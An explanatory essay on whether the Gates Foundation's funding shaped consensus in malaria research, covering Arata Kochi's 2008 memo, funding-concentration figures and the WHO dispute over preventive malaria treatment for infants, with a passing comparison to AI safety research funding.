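# The Gates Foundation and Malaria Research: A Precedent for Consensus Shaped by a Single Funder

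## What did WHO's malaria chief complain of in 2008?

The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, a private charity based in Seattle, became the world's biggest donor for diseases of the poor, including malaria, within a few years of its founding in 2000. In February 2008 the New York Times reported that Arata Kochi, who ran the malaria programme of the World Health Organization (WHO), had written to his superior that the foundation's money was turning leading malaria scientists into a "cartel". Kochi worried that researchers who depend on the same donor have reasons to back one another that have little to do with evidence. He did not accuse anyone of fraud in the published parts of the memo. The same worry applies to any field that relies on one donor, and artificial intelligence safety research is a recent example.

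### Malaria research before and after the Gates money

Malaria is a parasitic disease that mosquitoes spread from person to person. Estimates in 2008 put its death toll at about a million people a year, most of them African children. The Gates Foundation's malaria page, citing WHO's annual report, gives 597,000 deaths for 2023, about 95 percent of them in Africa.

WHO, the United Nations health agency, has a malaria department that tracks the disease, draws up policy and gives governments technical help, according to WHO's *Global Malaria Programme*. The department pays for very little research. Chris Hentschel, who ran a drug-development partnership called Medicines for Malaria Venture, told Science (2006) that WHO had no powers of enforcement and a very small budget. But health ministries and large buyers of medicines look to WHO's recommendations, so a dispute over who shapes them concerns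 most of the agency's influence.

Malaria research was in a poor state when the foundation arrived. *The Global Health System* (Keusch, Kilama and colleagues, 2010) traces the decline. Drug companies had largely given up on tropical infections by the late 1980s. Between 1975 and 1994, donors gave the affected countries less than $20 million a year for malaria control, and worldwide spending on malaria research was an estimated $84 million in 1993. WHO's standing had also fallen. Research and aid agencies from rich countries set up a joint malaria initiative in 1998, partly because they thought WHO lacked the scientific depth and resources for the job.

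The foundation immediately increased the scale of malaria research funding. The Scientist's *Bill Gates is opening windows on world health* describes an early grant of $40 million to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine for malaria work, including field trials of drugs, vaccines and insecticides. Eleanor Riley, who co-directed the project, said people in the field would normally call $1–2 million a large grant. At that time, three experts made the key recommendations on about $550 million a year of the foundation's global health money. By 2004, according to Keusch and colleagues, malaria research spending from all sources had reached $323 million.

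### The memo and its four claims

Kochi wrote the memo in late 2007 to Margaret Chan, WHO's director general. Chan saw it and did not respond. In mid-February 2008 it was circulated to the heads of several WHO departments, with a note asking whether they were having similar struggles with the foundation. The New York Times obtained a copy and published the story on 16 February as *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008). Global Health Watch's *The Gates Foundation*, a critical chapter by a network of health activists and academics, says Kochi released the memo himself, but McNeil does not name the source.

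The full text of Kochi's complaint does not seem to have been made public, so people quote the passages McNeil selected. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008) repeated them three days later, and *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention*, a paper on cancer screening in Vietnam, relies on the same sentences. Reporters pick the sharp lines, so any evidence or qualifications Kochi included are mostly missing from the public record. McNeil does report that Kochi thought the money was crucial and called its consequences "largely unintended".

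The quotations contain four claims, and one can accept some of them while rejecting others.

Kochi's best-known complaint was about a cartel. He wrote that many leading malaria scientists now had their research money tied to one another's, which gave each of them "a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others". In economics, a cartel is a set of firms that agree not to compete, but the scientists Kochi described would not need an agreement. Suppose two teams hold parts of one large programme grant, and one notices a flaw in the other's trial. If it publishes the criticism, the whole programme looks weaker when the grant comes up for renewal, and the critics put their own salaries at risk. Both teams can work this out without the funder telling them.

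Kochi also complained that independent reviews of research proposals were becoming hard to get. A useful reviewer has to know the subject and have no stake in the outcome, but as one funder's grants spread through a small field, more of the people who know the subject have a stake. Kochi was talking about proposals, which are reviewed to decide what gets funded. Readers soon stretched his point to scientific review in general, as Foreign Policy Blogs' *Does Gates's Money Buy Too Much Influence?* (2008) did on the day the story ran.

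Kochi also wrote that the foundation had a vested interest in seeing data it had paid for turned into official recommendations, and that this could have "implicitly dangerous consequences" for how the world makes health policy. His example was intermittent preventive treatment in infants (IPTi), which means giving babies doses of a malaria drug at routine vaccination visits, whether or not they are infected. WHO scientists had doubts about IPTi, and Kochi said their objections met "intense and aggressive opposition" from the foundation and the scientists it backed. This is the only concrete case in the published quotations, so it is the best one for checking his complaint against a record.

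Last, Kochi called the foundation's decision-making "a closed internal process" and said that it was "accountable to none other than itself". This complaint was mainly about governance, and he was right about the formal arrangements. Global Health Watch reports that the Gates family governed the foundation without a board of trustees, and that the foundation had no duty to answer to a legislature, WHO or the governments of poor countries. This does not show whether those arrangements did any harm.

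Defining a few terms makes these claims easier to test. A consensus is broad agreement among the researchers who work on a question, firm enough that outsiders act on it without rechecking the evidence. It deserves that trust to the extent that the researchers reached their views independently. An agenda effect is a funder's influence on which questions researchers study. If a funder pays only for vaccine trials, in ten years the field will know a lot about vaccines. A conclusion effect is a funder's influence on what researchers find or say about a question they are studying, as when a scientist who doubts a trial keeps quiet because the same donor funds both the trial and the scientist's own team. A funder-shaped consensus is agreement that owes part of its strength to who received money rather than to the evidence.

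Every funder influences which research gets done by choosing what to pay for. The complaint about a cartel is more serious because it concerns alleged influence over what researchers conclude. The difficulty of finding reviewers could lead to either kind of influence, depending on whether friendly reviewers only steer money towards familiar projects or also let weak work through. The complaint about policy concerns a later stage, when officials decide how to act on existing results.

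### The replies

Tadataka Yamada, who had come from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline to run the foundation's global health programme, disagreed with Kochi's conclusions. He told McNeil that the foundation did not second-guess the scientists it backed or "hold captive" any of them, and that it encouraged "a lot of external review". His reply addressed direct interference, which Kochi does not appear to have alleged, better than it addressed the complaint about reviewers. Kochi argued that people outside the foundation were often part of its network of grants, and even extensive external review does not help if the reviewers share the same interest. Yamada said he did not know the details of the IPTi dispute and added that researchers often differ over what findings mean for policy.

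Christine McNab, Chan's spokeswoman, called the memo the view of one department and said that WHO's relations with the foundation were cordial. She also pointed out that WHO's policies are set by committees that include people other than Gates-financed scientists. This is a reasonable defence, since a committee with outsiders on it can resist a lobby. But she also conceded by this that scientists with Gates money sat on the committees. How much that mattered depends on how many there were and what they did.

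The foundation gave its fullest answer on accountability in writing to Global Health Watch. It said that grantees had to report against agreed milestones, that it often paid for third-party evaluations, and that it published information on all its grants. These measures let the foundation check its grantees, and some let the public see where the money goes, but they don't give anyone outside the foundation the power to overrule it, which Kochi said was missing.

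Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, told McNeil that the memo was "dead right". He had dealt with Gates-financed policy groups and described them as cowed into "stomach-churning group think". But his explanation differed from Kochi's. He thought scientists feared the foundation's head of malaria, Regina Rabinovich, whom he called "autocratic", rather than the foundation itself. Rabinovich declined to respond. Yamada called the description "unfortunate and inaccurate" and said that he was not a grantee of hers, though she was very knowledgeable and entitled to her opinions.

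The two accounts call for different remedies. If one manager frightens people, replacing that manager solves the problem, but linked grants would go on producing the incentives Kochi described even under a kind director. Both accounts can also be true, since scientists can avoid an overbearing official at a minor charity much more easily than one in charge of their field's largest budget. Yamada's remark that he was not a grantee of Rabinovich's supports this, because it means he was not one of the people with reason to be afraid. Attaran was no partisan of WHO. When the agency issued new malaria estimates later in 2008, he dismissed them as "better fudging", as McNeil reported in *Revisions Sharply Cut Estimates on Malaria* (2008). His agreement was therefore not a favour to WHO, but because he criticises so readily, it is also weaker evidence than agreement from someone who seldom complains.

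### Kochi as a witness

Kochi had seen the dealings between WHO and the foundation from the inside, and he put his name to what he wrote. That was unusual: the 21 health experts whom Global Health Watch interviewed about the foundation all asked for anonymity or preferred to speak off the record. He was also writing against his employer's financial interest, because WHO was itself among the foundation's ten largest grantees. (The tie has grown closer since. According to Undark's *The Gates Foundation's Global Reach Expands, to Mixed Reviews* (2025), the foundation has now become WHO's largest funder.)

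Kochi had a strong record in public health. According to Boseley's (2006) Lancet profile, *Arata Kochi*, he took over WHO's neglected tuberculosis programme in 1989 and promoted DOTS, a standard treatment strategy in which health workers watch patients take their drugs. By WHO's figures, the share of tuberculosis patients receiving approved treatment rose from 2 to 60 percent under him.

He lost that job in a fight with donors. Relias Media's *Surprise ouster of Kochi marks passage of an era* reports that Kochi insisted that WHO alone should control Stop TB, a new division meant to widen partnerships against the disease. He also wanted control of a planned fund for tuberculosis drugs. The day before a meeting that the Rockefeller Foundation had called to create the fund, Kochi got WHO's then director general to pull out. Kochi was removed soon afterwards. Even so, Jim Kim of the charity Partners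 in Health said that the tuberculosis community owed him an "enormous debt of gratitude".

Kochi took over malaria in late 2005 and was no gentler. In January 2006 he gave 18 drug companies three months to stop selling artemisinin, the best malaria drug available, without a partner drug, because using it alone makes resistance more likely. Brian Greenwood of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine told Science that antagonising the industry was "not a sensible strategy". Hentschel, whose Medicines for Malaria Venture was a major Gates grantee, backed Kochi, so the foundation's money had not divided people into two camps at that point. By June, Boseley reports, 13 of the 40 companies then selling the drug alone had promised to stop.

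With the memo, Kochi had objected twice in a decade to a rich American foundation moving into territory he thought belonged to WHO. He did not oppose consensus itself. In an interview quoted in Center for Global Development's *Arata Kochi* (2006), he said he wanted the field to agree on his department's strategies once it had developed clear ones. One could read the memo as a complaint that others were now forming that consensus.

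WHO also had institutional reasons to feel threatened. Some scientists said privately that the foundation was building its own WHO, and they pointed to its $105 million grant for a new institute in Seattle that would judge treatments and rank health systems, both core WHO tasks. Kochi also disagreed openly with the foundation over goals. In October 2007, around the time of the memo, Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria. *Eradicate Malaria?* (2008), a New York Times article from March of that year, reports Kochi's view that existing tools could cut cases by 90 percent, but that trying to eliminate the last 10 percent would be hugely expensive and would distract governments from routine control. Chan, his director general, had endorsed the Gateses' call from the conference stage, so Kochi was at odds with her as well as with the foundation.

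Foreign Policy Blogs wrote at the time that the affair could easily be a turf war and Kochi could still be right. But given the rivalry, he would probably have complained whether or not the scientists were protecting one another, so his complaint is only weak evidence that they were, and his specific claims need other support.

Kochi's own handling of evidence had flaws. On 31 January 2008, about two weeks before the memo surfaced, WHO released results from the records of 30 rural hospitals and clinics. Scientific American reported that malaria deaths among young children fell between 2005 and 2007 by 66 percent in Rwanda, 51 percent in Ethiopia, 34 percent in Ghana and 33 percent in Zambia. In the Times story *Nets and New Drug Make Inroads Against Malaria* (2008), Kochi spoke of "a very drastic impact" and said that the same measures everywhere could cut the burden by 80 to 85 percent in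 most African countries within five years. The Ghana results should have made him more cautious. Ghana had bought few mosquito nets, and in Medindia's version of the story, child deaths from other causes there fell by 42 percent, more than deaths from malaria, so something besides malaria control was evidently affecting the figures.

A year later *Did Bill and Melinda Gates Claim Malaria Victories Based on Phony Numbers?* (2009), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute, charged that Kochi had rushed a dubious report to the press. WHO never finalised that report, and its World Malaria Report of September 2008 still counted Rwanda as a success but described the effects of control as "less clear" in Zambia and "not yet visible" in Ethiopia. Salmon (2009), in *Malaria: Easterly vs Gates*, replied that smaller studies did find large falls in child malaria deaths, including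 67 percent in Rwanda and 62 percent in Ethiopia. Those two figures match the results of Otten, Aregawi and colleagues (2009), in *Initial evidence of reduction of malaria cases and deaths*, but that study is not much of an independent check, because several of its authors worked for WHO and it used the same kind of clinic records, in Ethiopia from a convenience sample. A commentary later that year, *Caution is required when using health facility-based data*, welcomed the study but listed pitfalls in its method. The gains in Rwanda look real, but the claim for Ethiopia was stronger than what WHO was prepared to say a few months later.

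Kochi publicised favourable in-house data before the review was finished, which is uncomfortably close to what he accused the foundation of doing with IPTi. This weakens his credibility as a judge of evidence. It weakens the memo less, because the memo rests on what he had seen of people and committees, not on mortality statistics. It also does not fit well with the idea of a personal vendetta, since the figures were good news for everyone who gave money to fight malaria, and the Gateses were still repeating versions of them in early 2009.

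NYU DRI notes in its post that Kochi was no longer WHO's malaria chief by the time of the September 2008 report, about seven months after McNeil's article. NYU DRI doesn't explain why he left, and there seems to be no public explanation. The timing is consistent with a dismissal over the memo, but equally with a retirement or a routine reshuffle. WHO appointed a permanent successor, Robert Newman from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in July 2009.

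## How much of malaria research did the Gates Foundation pay for?

Kochi's complaint depends on malaria scientists not having been able to find other funders easily. Otherwise, few would have had much reason to protect a Gates-funded colleague. The best figures come from G-FINDER, an annual survey of spending on neglected disease research, whose data begin in 2007, the year Kochi wrote his memo. They show that the foundation was the largest funder of malaria research that year, providing between a quarter and a third of the money.

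### The foundation's share since 2007

*Neglected Disease Research and Development* (Moran, Guzman and colleagues, 2011), the survey's third report, lists the main malaria funders for 2007 to 2009. The foundation raised its spending by about 40 percent in 2008. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, gave a little under a fifth of the total each year, and drug and biotechnology companies together gave a similar amount. The US Department of Defense, the Wellcome Trust (a British charity), the European Commission and the UK's Medical Research Council each gave roughly 3 to 7 percent.

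| Year | Gates Foundation | NIH | All malaria research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $124m (26.6%) | $84m (18.0%) | $468m |
| 2008 | $174m (32.1%) | $105m (19.3%) | $542m |
| 2009 | $182m (30.7%) | $116m (19.5%) | $595m |
| 2023 | $181m (26%) | $201m (29%) | $690m |
| 2024 | $174.5m (24%) | $197.3m (27%) | about $730m |

The first three rows are in 2007 dollars and the others are in recent dollars, so only the shares are comparable between the two groups. After inflation, the foundation now spends a good deal less on malaria research than it did in 2009.

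The NIH has since overtaken it. In 2013 the NIH gave 25 percent and the foundation 22. The figures for 2023 come from Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), a later report from the same survey. Those for 2024 come from Wanyoike (2025), in *Top funders for malaria-related research and development globally*, an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, which puts industry second with 25 percent. (The 2024 total is the one those percentages imply.)

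The foundation was the largest funder when Kochi complained, so "dominant" is fair in that sense. But other funders provided more than two-thirds of the money in each of these years.

The foundation mattered much more to malaria research than to the budget for nets and pills. Worldwide spending on the malaria response was $3.9 billion in 2024, according to WHO's *World malaria report 2025 partner briefing* (2025). That is more than five times the research total. From 2021 to 2023, the Global Fund, an international financing body, supplied 65 percent of donor spending on the response and the US government 28 percent, according to *A changing global malaria response* (Varkonyi, Lenz and colleagues, 2025). The European Union and a World Bank fund gave 2 percent each, and no other donor, including the foundation, gave more than 1 percent directly.

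### Can one trust a survey that the foundation paid for?

The Gates Foundation funded G-FINDER in 2011 and was still funding it in 2025. Impact Global Health also received core funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research. Even the policy brief by Varkonyi and colleagues relies on Gates-funded research. It is hard to find figures on malaria funding that the foundation did not help pay for, which is a small example of what Kochi described.

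Even so, the dollar amounts are probably sound. For entries above $0.5 million, the survey's staff compared what funders reported paying with what recipients reported receiving, and asked both sides about any mismatch. They took data on NIH grants from the agency's own database. All 27 organisations they considered most important supplied data for 2009. It is also unclear whether the foundation would want its share to appear larger or smaller, since a large share makes it look both generous and overbearing.

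The survey's scope is a bigger problem. It covers the development of new products, such as drugs, vaccines, diagnostic tests and insecticides, and the basic science behind them. It leaves out bed nets, training and research on how to put existing tools into practice. IPTi uses an existing drug in a new way, so research on it is a borderline case. The totals may therefore miss some of the research Kochi was arguing about, and the foundation's share of that missing research could be higher or lower than its overall share.

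### How concentrated was the field?

The largest funder's share is a crude measure, because 32 percent means one thing if a single rival holds the other 68 and another if two hundred small funders do. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first funder's share of all the money, written as a fraction, and n is the number of funders. The index is 1 with a single funder and 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 with five equal funders. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which is easier to picture. Because the shares are squared, large funders contribute most of the index, so gaps in the data on small ones hardly change it.

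The 2008 figures from Moran and colleagues work out like this:

| Funder, 2008 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | 0.321 | 0.103 |
| NIH | 0.193 | 0.037 |
| Industry, counted as one | 0.167 | 0.028 |
| US Department of Defense | 0.056 | 0.003 |
| Wellcome Trust | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| European Commission | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| UK Medical Research Council | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| All others, squared one by one | 0.131 | about 0.001 |

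The squares of the funders' shares add up to about 0.18. Since 1 divided by 0.18 is between five and six, malaria research funding in 2008 was about as concentrated as it would be with five or six equal funders. The foundation's squared share alone makes up more than half of the total.

Counting industry as one funder overstates the concentration, since the companies made their decisions separately. The true value is unknown because the survey combines their figures to protect confidentiality. But even if industry consisted of countless tiny firms, the index would fall only to 0.15, which is equivalent to between six and seven funders of equal size.

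Company money hardly counts for a scientist looking for a grant, though. Moran and colleagues note that the big drug companies do not operate on a grant basis and mostly reported their own staff and project costs. Without industry, the foundation's share of the 2008 money rises to 39 percent and the index to 0.22, equivalent to fewer than five equal funders. These figures probably better describe the field as academic researchers experienced it.

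Malaria funding was not extremely concentrated by the standards of neglected diseases. In the same year, the NIH paid for 55 percent of the HIV research in the survey, and the index for HIV comes to about 0.33, equivalent to three equal funders. Nick Chapman, a researcher on the survey, said in December 2017 that two donors had supplied two-thirds of all neglected-disease research money over the previous ten years (Devex, *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns*). The top two funders of malaria research supplied about half of the money for that disease.

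HIV research funding was more concentrated than malaria research funding, so if concentration were enough to produce a cartel, HIV research should have had a worse one. The index counts each funder as a single decision-maker, regardless of how it decides. The NIH sends applications to panels of outside scientists, many of them at universities that compete with one another. The foundation, in its early years, relied on just three experts for its key recommendations. Scientists probably have more reason to worry about any one person's opinion of them when their funder has only a handful of decision-makers.

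The index rose between 2008 and 2024, even though the foundation's own share fell by about eight points. The three largest shares for 2024 alone contribute at least 0.19, slightly more than the whole index for 2008. The index rose because industry's share grew from 17 to 25 percent. Malaria research can therefore appear to have become more or less concentrated, depending on how the companies are counted.

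### Field-wide share and dependence

A research group's dependence on a funder is the share of its budget that the funder provides. That share can be very high even when the funder provides a modest share of the field's money, and none of these figures measures it for a particular group.

In a hypothetical field of a hundred equal research groups, a charity that pays for 32 percent of all the work could distribute its money in different ways. If it supplied 32 percent of every group's budget, losing the grant would hurt but most groups would survive. However, everyone reviewing a colleague's proposal would have some stake in the charity's goodwill. If it instead supplied the entire budgets of 32 groups and gave nothing to the other 68, only those 32 would have to avoid offending it.

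Kochi's complaint about reviewers is most plausible under the first arrangement. Fear of speaking out is more likely under the second, but so is open criticism from people with nothing to lose. The actual arrangement in 2008 was presumably somewhere between the two, and a table of funders can't show where.

Reviewers without ties to the foundation can become scarce even when it funds a fairly small share of the field's researchers. If it funds a third of the qualified reviewers and an agency picks three at random, the chance that none of them has a tie is two-thirds cubed, or about 30 percent. Large grants shared among several institutions make this worse because they create ties to more people for the same amount of money.

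Some groups clearly depended heavily on the foundation, such as the malaria project at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine that its early $40 million grant paid for. Non-profit product development partnerships, including Medicines for Malaria Venture, depended on it even more. These partnerships develop medicines that companies have no commercial reason to make, and they received $530 million in 2009 for all neglected diseases, according to Moran and colleagues. *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026) describes the foundation as by far their largest backer. The most generous government, the UK's, gave them $40 million in 2023.

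Other funders were also poor substitutes for the foundation in some kinds of work. Moran and colleagues found that many governments tended to favour basic research and institutions in their own countries. A laboratory biologist in Maryland who fell out with the foundation could apply to the NIH, but a team running drug trials in Tanzania had fewer other funders to approach.

### New money and small specialities

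A funder's share of the total can also understate its influence on new research. Existing money is often committed to current staff and projects, so researchers who want to start something new compete for whatever money has been added. Funding for malaria research grew by $73 million in 2008. The foundation and the NIH supplied 95 percent of that increase, and the foundation alone supplied about two-thirds.

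That figure compares 2008 with 2007, which Moran and colleagues advise against because the survey added many new participants in 2008. The expansion probably understates how much of the increase came from the foundation and the NIH. The Indian Council of Medical Research, for example, first appears in 2008 with $8 million, which counts as growth although it may have been spending the money all along. Without the council, the foundation and the NIH account for more than the entire increase, because spending by all other funders combined fell slightly.

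The year 2008 was also exceptional. In 2009 the same two funders supplied only 38 percent of the increase, and the foundation's part was about a sixth. Kochi wrote his memo in late 2007, so he cannot have been reacting to the 2008 figures. But they show that the foundation's role in funding was growing when the memo became public, which may help explain why it found an audience.

The foundation's share of funding varied a lot between specialities, and its importance as a funder is clearest in mosquito control. Research on new insecticides and similar products received only $26.7 million worldwide in 2009, after more than doubling in a year, and the foundation provided nearly 90 percent of the increase. The foundation's extra money alone, some $12 or $13 million, was nearly half of all spending in the speciality, so its full share must have been at least that high. It has continued to fund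 this work, giving $16 million in 2022 and $26 million in 2023 to IVCC, a partnership that develops mosquito-control products, followed by a grant of $85 million in 2024.

The foundation's recent share of malaria vaccine funding is smaller than its share of malaria research funding as a whole. Varkonyi and colleagues estimate that it contributed $23 million of the $148 million spent in 2023, and Impact Global Health reports that the increase that year went mainly to the foundation's own medical research institute. Money spent there gives it less influence over outside scientists. Spending on malaria biologics (drugs made from living cells, such as antibodies) fell by 45 percent to $15 million in 2023 after a jump the year before, and the foundation drove both changes. Researchers in such a small speciality have good reason to follow one donor's plans closely, whatever that donor's share of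 malaria research overall.

### Fewer funders after the American cuts

The number of organisations giving at least $10 million a year to malaria research fell from 15 in 2018 to 10 in 2023. Impact Global Health attributes this partly to cuts by public agencies in the US and the UK. The US Department of Defense, for instance, gave $7 million in 2023, 87 percent less than in 2018. With fewer large funders to turn to, researchers would have found the foundation harder to avoid even if its own funding had not changed.

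US policy has since removed more sources of malaria research funding. In 2025 the government's spending freeze closed the malaria vaccine programme at its aid agency, USAID, which had worked with Johns Hopkins and Oxford universities. The Global Health Technologies Coalition (GHTC) keeps a database, *Innovation Interrupted*, of research projects disrupted that year by changes in NIH and USAID support. In 2026 the GHTC also warned about a proposed reorganisation of the NIH's institute for infectious diseases. G-FINDER publishes its figures more than a year after the spending they cover, so the effect on malaria totals is not yet clear. As a rough guide, if the NIH halved its malaria spending from the 2024 level and all other funders, including the foundation, spent the same as before, the foundation's share would rise from 24 to about 28 percent.

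But the foundation cut its grants to product development partnerships by nearly a quarter in 2024, Anderson reports. The UK raised its support for them by 55 percent that year, though it is now cutting its aid budget. At a summit in Berlin in October 2026, Veronika von Messling of Germany's research ministry told the partnerships that funders could no longer keep an "underlying promise" that a good partnership would always find money somehow.

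## What happened in the dispute over preventive malaria drugs for infants?

Kochi's memo gave intermittent preventive treatment in infants (IPTi) as its example of Gates-backed scientists pushing their own results into policy. Researchers in London have since interviewed dozens of the people involved. WHO's experts recommended the treatment in 2006, withdrew their support in 2007 and restored it in 2009. There is no sign in the trial results that Gates money led scientists to report a stronger effect from the drug. But the foundation and some of its grantees pressed WHO hard for a favourable decision, and some scientists felt that their colleagues did not want to hear doubts.

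### The trial that raised hopes

Infants have little immunity to malaria. In intermittent preventive treatment in infants (IPTi), they usually get preventive doses at about two, three and nine months of age, during vaccination visits that most families already make. Most of the trials used sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine (SP), which protects for about 35 days per dose. It was cheap, costing about 23 US cents per dose to deliver in southern Tanzania, according to *Intermittent Preventive Treatment in Infants (IPTi)* (Conteh, 2012), a lecture at Imperial College London on the history of the policy.

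The first trial ran from 1999 to 2001 in Ifakara, Tanzania, where researchers randomly assigned 701 infants to SP or a placebo. They measured protective efficacy, the percentage by which a treatment cuts malaria cases:

protective efficacy = 1 − (malaria rate with the drug ÷ malaria rate with placebo)

The result was 59 percent. The drug also halved severe anaemia, and the researchers saw no rebound (extra illness after the doses stop). Rebound is a concern with preventive drugs because a child who avoids infection for a while may build up immunity more slowly.

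WHO's own tropical disease research programme paid for the trial, so the Gates Foundation had no part in this result. The result came when chloroquine, the most widely used malaria drug in Africa, was failing and health ministries had few other tools (Oliveira Cruz and Walt, 2013, *Brokering the boundary between science and advocacy*). For comparison, preventive measures in pregnancy had a pooled efficacy of 35 percent.

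### A consortium with a deadline

In 2003 the Ifakara researchers joined other teams to form the IPTi Consortium, with $28 million from the Gates Foundation. The foundation was also a member and took part in key meetings. UNICEF belonged too, as did staff from WHO, which would later have to judge the consortium's findings.

The Consortium told the foundation that it would have enough evidence for a policy recommendation by the end of 2005, a date members called the "green line". One participant interviewed for *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* (D'Souza and Parkhurst, 2018) recalled that colleagues took the term to mean "green for go", as though the data were bound to support the policy.

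The foundation also paid for a "Policy Platform" inside WHO's malaria department to prepare the trial evidence for WHO's reviewers. The platform's funding proposal had the subheading "Planning for Success" and assumed that the evidence would be favourable, according to *Evidence use for global health policy development* (D'Souza, 2018), the doctoral thesis on which the article with Parkhurst was based. One researcher told D'Souza that the Consortium seemed to have a "plant" in the department.

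This plan made little allowance for a negative answer, even considering that grant applicants have to sound optimistic. Staff who organise evidence for a committee can save time, but the plan also supports what Kochi said about the foundation's interest in policy, because the foundation was funding work towards a WHO recommendation before most of the trials had published results.

### How WHO changed its mind twice

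A proposed malaria policy had to pass three WHO committees, under a system Kochi had introduced. The first was the Technical Expert Group, which reviewed evidence on malaria drugs. In October 2006 it considered 11 studies, including six trials of SP in infants, three of them not yet published. It concluded that the benefits of IPTi seemed to outweigh the risks where SP still worked, provided health services monitored side effects and drug resistance. The next committee agreed in December.

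WHO then cancelled the third committee's meeting, due in May 2007, because final results had arrived from trials in Kumasi and Tamale, Ghana. The researchers reported some rebound anaemia and severe skin reactions that might have been Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal condition.

In 2006 the expert group had already counted five severe skin reactions among 3,967 infants given SP and one among 3,988 given a placebo. If the drug made no difference, six cases would still split at least that unevenly about one time in five, so the difference could have been due to chance. But these were healthy babies, and doctors normally accept less risk when preventing an illness than when treating one, so it was reasonable to pause and examine new reports.

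In June 2007, a month after the cancelled meeting, the foundation asked the US Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the evidence. It was reacting to a delay, not a refusal, as WHO's expert group did not meet again until October. A foundation staff member later told D'Souza that the request was meant to push WHO into acting. Several other interviewees thought it undermined WHO, and one Consortium member said that a body in Washington had no mandate to decide policy for African countries.

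In October 2007 the expert group said it could not recommend general use of IPTi. It cited the skin reactions, uncertainty about the benefit against severe malaria and anaemia, and doubts about whether SP would work against highly resistant parasites. The group still called IPTi promising and allowed for carefully monitored use where malaria in infants was very common.

Kochi wrote his memo around this time. In the passages Conteh reproduces, he called a recommendation "less and less straightforward" and urged WHO to keep its reviews independent of vested interests. His own experts had just carried out such an independent review, or were about to. The foundation had applied pressure, as he said, but by the end of 2007 it had failed to get the decision it wanted.

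The pressure may even have delayed approval by making an already cautious expert group more cautious. A member of the group told D'Souza that IPTi reached them as "a real political hot potato", with both the investigators and the foundation pushing for it. The group neither accepted nor rejected it, and asked for more information.

The Institute of Medicine finished its review in mid-2008. Its *Assessment of the Role of Intermittent Preventive Treatment for Malaria in Infants* called the treatment promising for infants in areas with moderate or high transmission and "worthy of continued investment". It also warned of problems with drug supply, resistance and public acceptance. Some people D'Souza interviewed were not surprised by this verdict, given who had commissioned the review. But the committee also recommended an independent audit of the Consortium's combined analysis, which it probably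 would not have done if it had been trying to please the Consortium's funder.

In April 2009 the expert group met again and recommended IPTi for areas with moderate to high transmission. WHO published the policy in March 2010 and limited it to places where resistance to SP was low.

By the 2009 meeting, the group had more safety data than in 2007, from a UNICEF pilot in six countries, a large rollout in Tanzania and the Consortium's safety panel. Kochi, whom many Consortium members suspected of disliking IPTi, had left. D'Souza describes his departure as early retirement but doesn't say what led to it. An acting director convened the meeting after Consortium members pressed for a date.

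A co-chair of the expert group had built a career on malaria drug resistance and strongly opposed using SP in this way, according to several interviewees, yet supported the recommendation in 2009. This suggests that the evidence mattered. Interviewees from both WHO and the foundation said that the pressure and the Institute of Medicine review had made no difference, though neither organisation would want to admit that a donor had swayed a WHO decision.

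Robert Newman, who took over WHO's malaria department that July, had been a member of the Consortium. *Intermittent Preventive Treatment in Infants for the Prevention of Malaria* (Odhiambo, Hamel and colleagues, 2010), which reports one of the Consortium's trials, lists him as an author. He arrived after the expert group's vote but before WHO published the policy, so his appointment cannot explain the vote. It does show how few people in the field there were to choose from.

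### Did Gates-funded trials report better results?

If the foundation's money had biased the science, the trials it funded would probably have shown the drug working better than other trials did. Oliveira Cruz and Walt list the main funders and results of eight trials. Those marked "Consortium" had Gates money.

| Trial site | Main funders | Protective efficacy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
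| Ifakara, Tanzania | WHO research programme | 59% (42 to 72) |
| Navrongo, Ghana | UK government | 30% (18 to 41) |
| Kumasi, Ghana | German government | 21% (9 to 31) |
| Tamale, Ghana | German government and a Berlin university hospital | 32% (20 to 43) |
| Lambaréné, Gabon | Consortium and German government | 23% (−24 to 52) |
| Manhiça, Mozambique | Consortium and a Spanish bank's foundation | 21% (4 to 35) |
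| Kisumu, Kenya | Consortium | 26% (6 to 41) |
| Korogwe and Same, Tanzania | Consortium | −7% (−46 to 22) |

None of the trials with Gates funding came close to the Ifakara result, and the one at Korogwe and Same found no protection from SP. An average that gives more weight to the more precise trials puts protection at about 18 percent in the four trials with Consortium funding and about 27 percent in the three later trials without it. That gap could easily be chance, but a biased funder would produce a gap in the opposite direction.

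The comparison is rough because the sites differed in more than their funding. The two settings with the weakest results were in East Africa, where resistance to SP was rising in some parts, and the Kisumu team combined SP with another drug. The Ifakara and Manhiça teams followed the same protocol but got very different results, as Menendez, Schellenberg and colleagues (2007) discuss in *Varying efficacy of intermittent preventive treatment for malaria in infants*. Several scientists worked on both trials, with WHO money at one site and Gates money at the other, and the Gates-funded trial found lower efficacy.

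Ifakara is the clear outlier. The Consortium's combined analysis of the six trials that used SP alone, which left out Korogwe and Same, gave an efficacy of 30 percent. Without Ifakara, the other five gave similar results, at about 26 percent. People tend to build large programmes on unusually good first results, and later results are usually worse, whoever funds the work. One interviewee told D'Souza that this had happened several times in malaria research.

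The fall in efficacy also looks worse than it was. The number of cases that a drug prevents depends on how much malaria there is to begin with. Conteh gives the rate in each trial's placebo group, from which one can work out the benefit for 1,000 infants over a year:

- Ifakara: 0.59 × 0.55 cases per infant × 1,000 = about 325 cases prevented
- Kumasi: 0.21 × 1.48 cases per infant × 1,000 = about 310 cases prevented

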